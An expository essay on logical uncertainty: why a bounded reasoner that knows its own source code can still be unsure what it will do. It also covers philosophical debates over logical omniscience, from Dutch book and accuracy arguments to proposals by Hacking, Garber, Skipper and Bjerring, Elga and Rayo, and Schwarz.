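# Why a bounded reasoner can hold its own source code and still not know what it will do

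## Having the code and knowing what it does

Source code is a complete description of the procedure that produces an agent's outputs. For a computer program, it is the program's text. By extension, a detailed enough description of a brain would be a person's source code. A deterministic program's code and input together determine its output, but someone who has both may still not know the output, because working it out takes time and memory. Every real agent is a bounded reasoner, meaning that it has limited amounts of these resources, so it can have a complete description of itself and still be unsure what it will do next. Bayesian probability theory, the usual theory of rational belief, does not allow for this kind of uncertainty.

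*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows which algorithm the computer runs, but she can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, which she has never worked out.

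Her ignorance of the coin is empirical uncertainty, because she can't find out how it landed without looking. Her ignorance of the digit is logical uncertainty, which concerns what her information implies. She could look the digit up or watch the output wire, but given enough time she could also work it out with pencil and paper, since the program and the definition of pi already fix the answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, published a paper on logical uncertainty by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs, and adds that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this kind.

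Indexical uncertainty is different again, because it concerns the reasoner's own place in the world. Suppose two identical machines run the same program on the same input, one in Oslo and one in Lima, and the program has a full and correct description of the world, including both machines. Even if it has worked out every consequence of that description, it may still be unable to determine which machine it is running on.

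### The perfect Bayesian reasoner

A perfect Bayesian reasoner is an idealised agent whose degrees of belief are coherent, meaning they obey the probability axioms: no probability is negative, logical truths have probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. It changes its beliefs only by conditioning: when it learns evidence E, its new probability for a hypothesis H is the old P(H and E) divided by the old P(E).

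Neither condition mentions computing power. Between them they nonetheless rule out any doubt about the digit, and three lines are enough to show it:

1. If A implies B, then B holds either together with A or without A, and these cases exclude each other. So P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A).
2. Let A be the basic axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi, of which the reasoner is certain, and let B be whichever statement about the parity of the 87,653rd digit is true. A finite calculation leads from A to B, so A implies B.
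3. Therefore 1 = P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ 1, and the reasoner is certain of B.

Garrabrant and colleagues put the same point more starkly, saying that a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the right digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. They trace the observation to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The derivation works because "implies" refers to a relation between statements, which holds whether or not anyone has noticed it or has the resources to.

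Logical omniscience is the general property of being certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one is certain of. Logicians who study knowledge encountered it separately. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book with identifying it, and states the rule behind it as a closure condition: if φ implies ψ, and the agent knows φ, then the agent knows ψ. This rule does not involve probabilities, so the problem is not limited to Bayesian probability. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) attributes the problem to an assumption of unlimited computing power, and its larger goal is a decision theory that accounts for the resources that reasoning uses.

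The reasoner can't fix this by keeping the rest of the theory and giving probability 1/2 to "odd" and 1/2 to "even" until it has done the sum. Bloom and Demski show why in *Logical Uncertainty*, using the googolth digit of pi, the one at position 10<sup>100</sup>. Either "odd" or "even" is false, and in classical logic a false statement of arithmetic contradicts the axioms and so implies every statement, including "I will win a billion dollars". By line 1 above, the reasoner must then give that statement, like every other, a probability of at least 1/2, and should value the bet at half a billion dollars.

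The obvious fix is to apply the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues note that several people have proposed this, including the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967. The fix blocks the absurd bet, but it gives no guidance on what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is the only time a bounded reasoner needs them.

A perfect Bayesian cannot learn anything by thinking. It already assigns probability 1 to every theorem, so when it conditions on a theorem T that it has just calculated, P(H and T) / P(T) equals P(H), and none of its beliefs change. Representing uncertainty so that one can learn from mere thinking or computing is a problem that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, call Savage's challenge, after the statistician L. J. Savage.

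Logical ignorance also makes it harder to learn from evidence. To update on an observation, a Bayesian needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to it, and Bloom and Demski point out that this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Suppose the computer contains either the pi program or a device that tosses a fair coin, with even odds, and the word "odd" appears on the screen. If the 87,653rd digit is odd, the probability of the pi program should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If the digit is even, it should fall to 0. An observer who has not worked out the digit and thinks odd and even are equally likely stays at 1/2, so she learns nothing about which one the computer contains.

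### An agent that is certain of its own code

Now let the program be the reasoner itself. Let C be the statement "my source code is c and my input is x", and suppose that running c on x produces y. Then C, together with arithmetic, implies "my output is y". A perfect Bayesian that is certain of C is therefore certain of its next output, and if it also knows its future inputs, it is certain of its later outputs too.

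Any uncertainty the agent has left comes from outside. If a fair coin decides between an input that leads to y and an input that leads to z, the agent gives each output probability 1/2 but knows what it would do in either case. If it is unsure which of two programs it is, but both would produce y, it is certain that it will produce y. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such an agent, Alexei, a video-game player who can hold every possible game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what each possible game would do when he presses a button.

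The same holds if the code describes the whole world. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its universe and still be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. A well-informed physicist seems to be in this position, but it does not fit the Bayesian idea of knowledge because, as they write, "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs."

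An agent that is already certain of its own output can have trouble choosing. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Under a common decision rule, the agent compares the results it expects from each action. But if it already knows that it will take the ten, then P(takes the five) = 0, and the probability of any result given that it takes the five is 0/0, which is undefined. The rule fails for exactly the options that the agent knows it will reject. A perfect Bayesian with full knowledge of its code faces this problem because it has nothing left to find out about its own choice. A commenter on *Approaching logical probability*, a LessWrong post, went further and suggested that probabilities may be the wrong tool for logical uncertainty altogether, because a known program's output is a logical fact and an agent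 settles such a fact when it decides what to do. The commenter offered no replacement.

### Three questions on LessWrong

People do not have access to their own source code, and it is not obvious how any of this applies to them. A LessWrong member writing as cousin_it raised the problem on 24 July 2014 in a short post, *Three questions about source code uncertainty*. Decision theorists often discuss programs that know their own source code, and cousin_it was confused about how their theory applies to people, or even to programs that don't know theirs. cousin_it asked three questions: Am I uncertain about my own source code? If I am, is the uncertainty logical, indexical or something else? And what is the mathematically correct way to handle it?

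Most replies to the question of whether a person is uncertain about her own code amounted to yes. One commenter argued that anyone who knew her own code could, given the resources, upload her mind to a computer straight away, and nobody knows how to begin. Knowing only that a brain is computable would not count, just as knowing what kind of machine a program runs on does not count as knowing its code. Another commenter preferred to judge by behaviour, and said that someone who can reliably answer hypothetical questions about her own actions knows how she functions. Someone replied that people often do not act as they think they would.

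The people who replied disagreed more about what kind of uncertainty this is. One called it empirical ignorance, since nothing in principle stops a person from learning her code, and she lacks only a scanner that can watch many individual neurons at once. Another agreed that this is true today, but said that a person with a complete scan of her own brain could answer some questions from it without knowing everything it implies. Her ignorance would then have changed from empirical to something closer to logical. I think this is the most useful remark in the discussion because, if it is right, a person could have all the data and still know little about herself.

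One commenter reached a similar conclusion by starting from self-observation. People cannot observe and remember everything they do, the commenter wrote, and could not work back from it to the code that would produce it: "Even the information that in theory is there, I can't process it." The commenter compared this to being unable to calculate the millionth digit of pi. Even someone who could process all of it would remain uncertain, the commenter argued, because many different programs would fit everything she has done so far but behave differently in situations she has never met. She could be any of them, which looked to the commenter like indexical uncertainty. On the definitions used here, this uncertainty is mostly empirical, since a scan or a new situation would help to settle which program is in her head. It becomes indexical only if several of the candidate programs really exist and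 she cannot tell which one she is. Another commenter added that even a perfect Bayesian can have indexical uncertainty, so it cannot be what distinguishes the human case.

That commenter also asked whether it makes sense to speak of a "computationally-limited but otherwise perfect Bayesian reasoner". The doubt is justified, because Garrabrant and colleagues, citing Good and the philosopher Clark Glymour, state that satisfying both coherence and Bayes' theorem requires logical omniscience. A reasoner with limited computing power lacks this, so little remains for "otherwise perfect" to describe. The comment is less convincing when it says that such a reasoner could have logical uncertainty but would not have a person's trouble predicting her own actions or running herself in simulation. A reasoner with its own code can fail to predict itself for the same reason it can fail to name a distant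 digit of pi, which is that it lacks the computing power to finish the calculation.

The discussion produced one mathematical argument about the correct way to handle the uncertainty. In probability theory, the probability that A and B are both true can be calculated as P(A) × P(B given A) or as P(B) × P(A given B), and the two results must agree. But suppose A is the statement "I am calculating this by the first method". A is then true if the reasoner uses the first method and false if it uses the second, so the two calculations can give different answers. The commenter expected a correct theory to drop the requirement that they agree. This is a suggestion, not a proof, and it applies only when the calculation is one of the things being reasoned about, as it is for an agent reasoning about its own code.

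Some participants rejected the starting point, arguing that brains may have no clean division between software and hardware and that neurons grow and change throughout life. The reply was that "source code" can mean any computable mathematical description of a thing, whatever the thing is made of. That definition is enough for the argument about implications, though it leaves open whether anyone could ever write such a description of a person.

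### Four positions towards a program

"Knowing the code" can describe quite different situations, as a small program illustrates. The program takes a whole number n, adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and reports whether the total is odd or even.

Someone without the code can only give the program inputs and observe its outputs. If she enters the numbers from 1 to 8, she will see odd, odd, even, even, odd, odd, even, even. She may well guess the pattern, but no finite number of trials can rule out a program that breaks it at an untested number, such as a million. Her uncertainty is empirical, and people are in roughly the same position with their own brains.

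Suppose someone has the code on a disk but has not read it. She does not need to observe anything more about the box, but she cannot predict its behavior any better than before she had the code. A person with a brain scan she cannot interpret is in the same position.

She can run the code to get an answer, but this can take a long time. If n is a trillion, the program performs about a trillion additions, which takes some 17 minutes at a billion a second. She then needs another run for each new value of n. She cannot feasibly try every input to a program that accepts any 64 binary digits, because there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> of them, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion runs a second.

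A reasoner with a short, proven account of what the code does can predict its output without running it. The sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2, which is odd exactly when n leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 on division by 4. Anyone who knows this needs only the last two digits of n. The answer is "even" for a trillion and also for a googol, which would require too many additions to carry out.

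For a perfect Bayesian, the last three positions are the same, because once it is certain of the code, it is also certain of the outputs and of every theorem about them. A bounded reasoner can be stuck in any of the positions and needs to do more computation to move to the next.

The work needed to find an answer depends partly on which methods people have discovered. Preuss, writing for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's news centre, describes a formula for pi that David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe found with a computer program in 1996. It calculates a chosen binary digit of pi without calculating the digits before it, which mathematicians had not believed possible. Finding such a digit then took less work, although pi had not changed and nobody had made a new observation of the outside world that bore on its digits. The formula speeds up the calculation but is much more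 limited than the "last two digits" kind of account, because it works for binary and not decimal digits, and the work still grows with the position of the digit.

### What a calculation costs

A program is a finite list of instructions, and its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes before it stops. Computer scientists usually express running time as a function of the input's length, n, and ask how fast it grows. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². If it runs in exponential time, such as 2<sup>n</sup>, the number of steps multiplies by a fixed factor each time the input gets one symbol longer. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the two compare as follows.

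| Input length n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2<sup>n</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

A machine a thousand times faster would let the exponential program handle inputs only about ten symbols longer. This is why theorists use polynomial time as the formal approximation of "feasible". The approximation is rough because n<sup>100</sup> is also a polynomial, and a program that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps is impractical.

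The length of an input is different from its size as a number. A short program that computes the digits of pi in order can find both the 87,653rd digit and the googolth. The first position takes five characters to write, and an ordinary computer can reach it very quickly. The second takes only 101 characters to write, but the program needs at least 10<sup>100</sup> steps to reach it, so its running time is exponential in the length of the input.

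Commenters on *Three questions about source code uncertainty* ran into this difference when arguing about simulating a person. One pointed out that a conversation over a channel that carries n bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible courses, so in principle some simulation would follow the right one. Another replied that this was a crude exhaustive search and doubted that the universe holds enough energy for 2<sup>n</sup> runs. Both can be right, because a task is computable if some program would eventually finish it, but tractable only if a program can finish it with resources that somebody might actually have. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and the table gives the time for 2<sup>100</sup> steps.

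Many theorems about hard problems are worst-case results, which concern the hardest inputs of a given length. For example, finding the smallest factor above 1 of a 20-digit number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on can take close to ten billion divisions if the number is prime, because the search has to continue up to the number's square root. But half of all 20-digit numbers are even, and for those the search ends after one division. Although the worst-case figure is correct, it is a poor guide to how long the search will take for a particular number. Similarly, even if a theorem proves that an agent cannot answer some questions about its own code, the agent may never need to ask one of them.

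## Philosophical arguments about the perfect Bayesian as a standard

A perfect Bayesian is certain of every logical truth without calculating anything. Nobody thinks people are like this, but many philosophers think a fully rational person would be. They hold that someone who is less than certain of a logical truth is not fully rational, even if she could never have worked it out. They give two main arguments for this.

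### Two arguments for certainty about logic

Take the sentence "If it is raining then the shop is open, or if the shop is open then it is raining." Logicians treat "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false. For the whole sentence to be false, it would have to be raining while the shop was shut and also not raining while the shop was open. That cannot happen, so the sentence is a tautology, meaning it is true in every possible case. This isn't obvious, and a reasoner who has not checked the cases might give the sentence a probability of 0.8.

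According to the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, this belief exposes her to a guaranteed loss. The argument assumes that someone with a probability of 0.8 considers 80p a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the sentence is true, and will sell such a bet for anything more.

1. She sells the bet for 90p.
2. The sentence is true whatever the weather, so she pays out £1 and loses 10p.

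A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner finds acceptable individually but that together lose her money in every possible case. De Finetti proved that she is safe from every Dutch book only if her probabilities are coherent, which requires her to assign probability 1 to every tautology.

James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew developed the accuracy argument, which uses a belief's distance from the truth and doesn't involve money. One way to measure this distance is to square the difference between the probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false).

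1. With a probability of 0.8, her inaccuracy is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 whatever the weather.
2. With a probability of 1, it would be 0 whatever the weather.

The argument also covers mistakes that involve several beliefs. Someone who assigns probability 0.6 to "the digit is odd" and 0.6 to "the digit is even" has a total inaccuracy of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. If she assigned 0.5 to each, the total would be 0.50 either way. Every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every logically possible case, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

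Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, replies that an accurate belief need not be rational. Someone who has never seen a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be more accurate if she were certain of it, but her certainty would have no basis. A defender of the accuracy argument can answer that the gain in accuracy occurs in every possible case, so it isn't just luck. That answer, like the Dutch book argument, depends on which cases count as possible.

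Both arguments count only logically possible outcomes, so they assume that someone has already separated these from the impossible ones. The reasoner in the example hasn't done this. As far as she can tell, some combination of weather and opening hours may make the sentence false, in which case she would keep the 90p. A bookmaker who wants to exploit her has to work out that there is no such combination.

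### Whether an ideal reasoner needs unlimited computing power

Savage saw in 1967 that this was a difficulty for his own theory of probability. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than she could win. In the same year, Hacking proposed applying the rules of probability only to implications that the reasoner has proved. The usual reply is that the theory describes an ideal, and that people's failure to reach an ideal is no objection to it.

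Robert Stalnaker asked what the perfect Bayesian is an idealisation of. A physicist who ignores friction removes one influence on a moving body to study the others, and the body still moves. Limits on computing are harder to set aside, because a being that already has every consequence of its information has nothing to compute. It makes no sense to describe such a being as processing information, so a model without these limits is no longer a model of reasoning.

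Dogramaci distinguishes two possible meanings of "ideally rational" and argues that neither supports logical omniscience. The first is a simplified model that leaves out limits on memory, time and speed. Such a model is easier to work with, but that is no reason to accept an absurd result it produces. The second is a person who always follows every norm of rationality. Dogramaci finds no such norm that tells people to calculate faster or remember more. A being that perfectly obeyed "calculate faster" would be an ideally fast calculator, which is different from being ideally rational.

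He admits that he has no deeper argument for this claim about rationality and appeals to the reader's grasp of the concept. Someone who thinks rationality includes working through more proofs can therefore reject his premise. She might point out that if thinking took no time or effort, a being would have no reason to leave any theorem unproved, since extra knowledge might improve its decisions. That is a good argument for logical omniscience in a being without limits, but it doesn't show that a being with limits makes a mistake whenever it leaves a theorem unproved.

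The philosopher David Christensen defends the ideal with an example about two hikers. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she is not confident that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that grizzly cubs are a sign of danger, but she doesn't know that there is one near Kelly. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen concludes that ignorance of logical consequences is a failing in a way that ignorance of facts is not, and that someone who removed every failing like Kelly's would be logically omniscient. Declan Smithies agrees, and adds that the logical facts themselves justify everyone in believing every logical truth.

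Dogramaci thinks they generalise too quickly. He borrows Gilbert Harman's idea that people should not clutter their minds with consequences that don't matter to them. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, and she can reach the conclusion in one simple step. Most people have no such interest in Fermat's Last Theorem. Smithies may be right that people are entitled to believe every logical truth, but that doesn't oblige them to. Christensen also compares rationality to chess, where even Garry Kasparov falls short of ideal play and nobody objects to the standard. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move on every turn, whereas a thinker can leave a question alone.

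This is less convincing for someone who cares about the answer, such as a person who has bet on the 87,653rd digit of pi. Dogramaci needs another reason why she may be unsure of the digit. His rule provides one, because it covers only consequences that are simple or that she recognises, and the digit is neither. But the calculation that leads to the digit consists entirely of simple steps, so this reason holds only if she has no duty to take an interest in each step in turn.

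### Watson and the note

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, present a case in which the thinker has to answer the question. Professor Moriarty gives John Watson a difficult logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. The problem takes experienced logicians hours, and noon is seconds away. Watson then learns that Moriarty has left a note with the answer within easy reach. He can make the small effort of looking at it or answer without looking.

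Watson may look at the note. But if his beliefs are coherent, he gives the correct solution probability 1 from the start. Suppose preventing the explosion is worth 1,000,000 units and looking at the note loses him 1. For comparison, suppose a more ordinary Watson considers 20 possible answers equally likely.

| | Expected value of answering without looking | Expected value of looking first |
|---|---|---|
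| Watson with coherent beliefs | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| Watson with 20 equally likely answers | 50,000 | 999,999 |

The standard theory applies only the top row, so it rules out looking at the note. A defender could say that a fully rational Watson would know the solution and wouldn't need the note. Elga and Rayo reply that it is still in some sense smart for the actual Watson to look, and that standard decision theory cannot express that sense. They conclude that the theory is incomplete, a weaker claim than that it is wrong about ideal agents.

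The simplest repair is to let Watson's beliefs be incoherent. Then he can be unsure of the solution, but nothing prevents him from being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Anyone who understands "and" should avoid that mistake. It is also unclear how he should make decisions. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who can press a piano key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her beliefs are incoherent, the same action may have different expected values under these two descriptions.

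A natural compromise is to demand coherence only where it is obvious. If A obviously implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and for implications that are hard to see there is no such rule. Elga and Rayo show that this cannot work. A proof is a chain of statements A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each one obviously implies the next. If the reasoner obeys the rule at every link, then

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ),

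and so P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), even if nobody could see at a glance that A₁ implies Aₙ. Any reasoner who is certain of the axioms and respects every obvious step is certain of every theorem that obvious steps can reach. The argument does not depend on where one draws the line between obvious and difficult, as long as long proofs consist of obvious steps.

### Degrees of incoherence

A reasoner can still break the rule by a little at each step. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and her probability falls by 0.005 at each one, from 1 for the axioms to 0.5 for the theorem. Each lapse is so small that it would be odd to class her with someone who is certain that it is both raining and dry.

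Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, provide a way to compare how incoherent people are. They take the loss that a set of bets guarantees and divide it by a measure of the size of the bets, because doubling the stakes doubles the loss without making anyone more incoherent. They try several measures of size, from the viewpoints of the gambler, the bookmaker and a neutral observer. If the size of a bet is the amount it pays, a probability of 0.8 for a tautology has a rate of incoherence of 0.2, and a probability of 0.99 has a rate of 0.01.

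Seidenfeld and colleagues propose these rates of incoherence as a guide for people who are unsure about logic and mathematics. Their outline also describes an older strategy, which lets a reasoner assign no probability to some logical combinations of her statements. The approach they propose instead lets her hold probabilities that break the axioms, and she can lower her rate of incoherence by thinking.

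An outsider can apply this measure more easily than the reasoner can. A bookmaker who knows only one step of the 100-step proof can sell her a bet on the earlier statement and buy one from her on the later statement, for a guaranteed profit of half a penny for each £1 bet. A bookmaker who knows the whole proof can do the same with the axioms and the theorem and make 50p. To find out how incoherent she is, the reasoner would need to know which statements follow from which, and she lacks that knowledge.

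She can sometimes reduce her incoherence without that knowledge. For example, she can estimate pi by having a computer pick random points in a square and counting how many fall inside an inscribed quarter-circle, because the expected share is pi/4. Ordinary Bayesian updating describes how she learns about pi from this computation. But the method is very slow for exact questions. She would need more than 10<sup>175,000</sup> points to reach the 87,653rd decimal digit, which someone with a better algorithm can calculate directly. The example shows that the approach can describe some mathematical learning, but sampling does not model learning from a proof.

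### Mercury's orbit and the problem of old evidence

Learning from a proof has mattered in science. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun faster than Newton's theory could explain, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In November 1915 Einstein derived this figure from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. He and other physicists took the result as strong support for the theory, although nobody had made a new observation of Mercury.

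In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesian theory has trouble with this. Let H be general relativity and E the statement about Mercury. Everyone already knew E, so P(E) = 1. Conditioning on E therefore leaves the probability of H unchanged, just as conditioning on a theorem does for a perfect Bayesian.

Daniel Garber's answer in 1983 was that physicists had learned something else in 1915, namely that H implies E. He treated "H implies E" as a separate statement with a probability of its own. Suppose a physicist gives general relativity a probability of 0.2. If the theory is true, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that Mercury's known motion follows from it. If it is false, a correct figure would be something of a coincidence, and she puts the chance at 0.3. When she learns of the derivation, her new probability for the theory is

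(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

The separate statement is necessary because a physicist who is already certain of E gives probability 0 to the case in which H is true and E is false. If the derivation only ruled out that case, it would not change the physicist's probabilities.

Garber's physicist is a Bayesian who can learn from a calculation, so she is closer to a real scientist than the perfect Bayesian is. But she is still logically omniscient within a limited language. Garber gives her the statements that matter to her current problem and requires her to be certain of every tautology she can form from them with "and", "or" and "not". Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that even a small language contains tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognise. To check a sentence built from 30 basic statements with a truth table, the physicist would have to go through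 more than a billion rows. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, add that people fail at logic because they have limited resources for reasoning in the vocabulary they have, not because that vocabulary is too small.

A defender could reply that Garber needed only to explain how a derivation can support a theory, and that a simplified model of a physicist is enough for that. This reply works for the history of science, but it doesn't help Watson, because the solution to his puzzle may well be a complicated tautology in a small language.

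### Possibilities not yet ruled out

Hacking's repair changes which cases the Dutch book argument counts as possible. A case is personally possible for someone if she does not know that it is false. A set of bets counts against her only if it loses in every case personally possible for her. Pettigrew has developed this idea and applied it to the accuracy argument and to learning.

Suppose someone has beliefs about two statements, "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even", where the digit is one she can calculate. Before she thinks about how the statements are related, four combinations of truth and falsity are possible for her, and she may assign any pair of probabilities, even 0.9 and 0.9. Once she notices that exactly one statement is true, two combinations remain, and her probabilities must add up to 1. Once she has calculated the digit, only one remains, and she must be certain. At each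 stage her probabilities must be coherent over the remaining combinations, and thinking removes possibilities just as observation does. A perfect Bayesian is then the special case of someone who has removed every logical impossibility.

This repair may be too weak to rule anything out. Hacking describes the personal version of implication as a "degenerate concept with no closure conditions". A person may not have made even a trivial inference, and then she does nothing wrong by ignoring it. Eells complained that on this view people are rational as long as they are unaware of their incoherence. Dogramaci makes a similar objection to a related proposal by Robbie Williams, in which the relevant possibilities are whatever might be true by the person's own lights. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of snow, but only a 75% chance of rain or snow. She looks incoherent,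 but one can excuse her by saying that she thinks it might rain and snow on the same day. If an excuse like this is always available, nobody ever breaks the rule.

A defender of Hacking can reply in two ways. The first is that ruling out a case and setting a probability are separate mental processes, and either can go wrong without the other. A student who completes a truth table and understands it has ruled out every case in which the formula is false. If she still gives the formula a probability of 0.5, she breaks the rule. The second reply concerns people who never bother to fill in the table. Hacking hinted that there might be better grounds for criticising them than a Dutch book. Pettigrew's grounds are that refusing to think is a bad decision when a minute's thought can be expected to gain more than the time and effort it takes. A later section covers how to calculate this value of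 computation.

These replies save the proposal from being empty, but they rely on facts about what the person has ruled out, which cannot be determined from her probabilities alone. Dogramaci tries to give the proposal a firmer basis by combining Hacking's idea with Harman's and stating the result as rules for reasoning. For example, someone who is considering a statement, together with evidence that puts her in a position to know it, must become certain of it on the basis of that evidence. She is not in a position to know a remote theorem until she has a proof.

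Certainty seems a lot to ask even then. Andrew Wiles's first public proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, as Dogramaci himself mentions, so a careful mathematician might keep some doubt about any long proof. Dogramaci thinks certainty is less demanding than it sounds, and that people can properly assign probability 1 to ordinary things they know, such as that they have hands. Readers who think of probability 1 as a willingness to bet at any odds are unlikely to agree.

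### A fixed number of reasoning steps

Skipper and Bjerring think that Hacking was right to impose no closure rules on what a person believes at a given moment, but that he left out what she is able to infer. They represent this ability by a list of inference rules and the maximum number of times, n, that she can apply them. With n = 0 she cannot reason at all, and as n grows without limit she becomes logically omniscient, provided the rules are complete.

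Under the main rule in their framework, if B follows from A within n steps and a reasoner gives A a probability of x, then some piece of reasoning of at most n steps would leave her with a probability of at least x for B. For example, someone who is 70% confident that it is raining can become at least 70% confident that it is raining or snowing by taking one step. Until she takes that step, she may give "raining or snowing" any probability.

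This avoids the problem that Elga and Rayo found with obvious implications. Suppose n is 10, B is 10 steps from A, and C is 10 steps from B. She can get from A to B, and someone who starts at B can get to C. But C may be 20 steps from A, which is too many for her. So being able to make short inferences no longer implies being able to make long ones.

To make this precise, Skipper and Bjerring use impossible worlds, which are lists of sentences that need not be consistent or complete. One such world may contain the axioms of arithmetic but leave out a theorem, or contain both A and B but not "A and B". Each world has a probability, and reasoning adds sentences to the lists. The usual formula for conditional probability, P(A and B) / P(B), no longer works, since a world can contain A and B separately without containing "A and B". They replace it with the share of the B-worlds that also contain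 A, weighted by probability, and show that Bayes' theorem still holds.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago have objected that this is a theory of what agents can infer, while a theory of rationality should also cover what they ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that ability at least limits obligation, if people are obliged to do only what they can do. They also doubt that anyone ought to draw every conclusion within reach, because doing so would fill her mind with trivialities, just as gathering all the available evidence would leave her with many useless facts. The reply seems fair, although it leaves open how Watson should use his last few seconds.

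A larger idealisation is that the framework ignores the work of finding a derivation. It counts a theorem as within reach if any derivation of at most n steps exists. If ten different inferences are available at each point, there are 10<sup>50</sup> sequences of 50 steps, and the reasoner may have to search through a great many of them before she finds a proof. A person can check a 50-step proof in an afternoon and still be unable to discover it in a lifetime. The number n is therefore a much better measure of how long a proof she can follow than of what she can prove on her own.

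### Beliefs in separate compartments

Elga and Rayo instead drop the assumption that a person has a single set of probabilities, building on work by David Lewis and by Stalnaker. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, divides Stalnaker's solution into two parts. The first is that people learn information about language from a deduction. The second is that deductive reasoning works by bringing together dispositions to act that were previously separate.

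In Elga and Rayo's example, two people are trying to complete a six-letter crossword entry that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one fills it in, and the other gives up. The second person can use what she knows when she is writing a letter to someone or is asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT, but not when she is looking at the blank squares. Elga and Rayo represent her by a table in which each row gives a separate set of probabilities for one type of situation, whereas a perfect Bayesian's table has only one row. In each situation, the second person should choose the action with the highest expected value according to that row's probabilities.

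Elga and Rayo explain how Watson can be unsure of a logical truth even though every row of his table is coherent: he can be unsure which sentences are true. In some possible worlds people use "and" differently than we do, and Watson may not have ruled those worlds out until he attends to a sentence. A logically competent person needs to have the facts about "and", "or" and "not" available only for the sentences she is attending to. Over a lifetime of situations she respects every obvious inference, but no single row of her table contains them all.

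They illustrate this with a bet. One of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a ticket that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

If Watson gives the sentence a probability of 0.1, the ticket seems to be worth £10 and he should buy it. Instead, he decides to think. He attends to the left half and sees that it is true exactly when S is. Then he works through the right half, which is true exactly when it is windy and not sunny. The two halves contradict each other, so the whole sentence is false and he declines. Each time he attends to a new part, the facts about that part become available to him, and he updates on them in the ordinary Bayesian way. Thinking is an option alongside buying and declining, and he should do it if its expected value is higher than theirs.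 This lets Elga and Rayo say that he is right to look at the note in the bomb case.

Even this model requires more than ordinary competence. Dogramaci showed Elga and Rayo the problem with an example from poker. A player is considering whether the next card from a full deck will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. He gives an ace a probability of 4/52, a heart 13/52, and the ace of hearts 1/52. The model then requires him to give "an ace or a heart" exactly 16/52 immediately, although many people would forgive him for not having done the sum. Elga and Rayo agree that this is a limitation, but reply that the model is a simplification and that a realistic account of what is obvious to a human being would be too messy for a short mathematical description. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the precise rule that made the model attractive.

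### Access and processing

In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz argues that most models in this debate have mistaken the problem. People don't observe someone's probabilities directly, only what she says and does. She may say she doesn't know the 12th digit of pi, or accuse a cashier of giving the wrong change when she has miscounted it herself. In some cases the ignorance is about words. A man in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know whether it is above 50 degrees Fahrenheit may know that it is above 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature.

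Chess is harder to explain in this way. Schwarz imagines making a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Afterwards someone explains that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, leaving Schwarz two possible replies, each of which leads to mate. The explanation would give him no new information, because he already knew how the bishop moves and where the pieces stood. He lacked access to that information because he had not put it into a form he could act on. A person with a complete scan of her own brain could have the same problem on a much larger scale.

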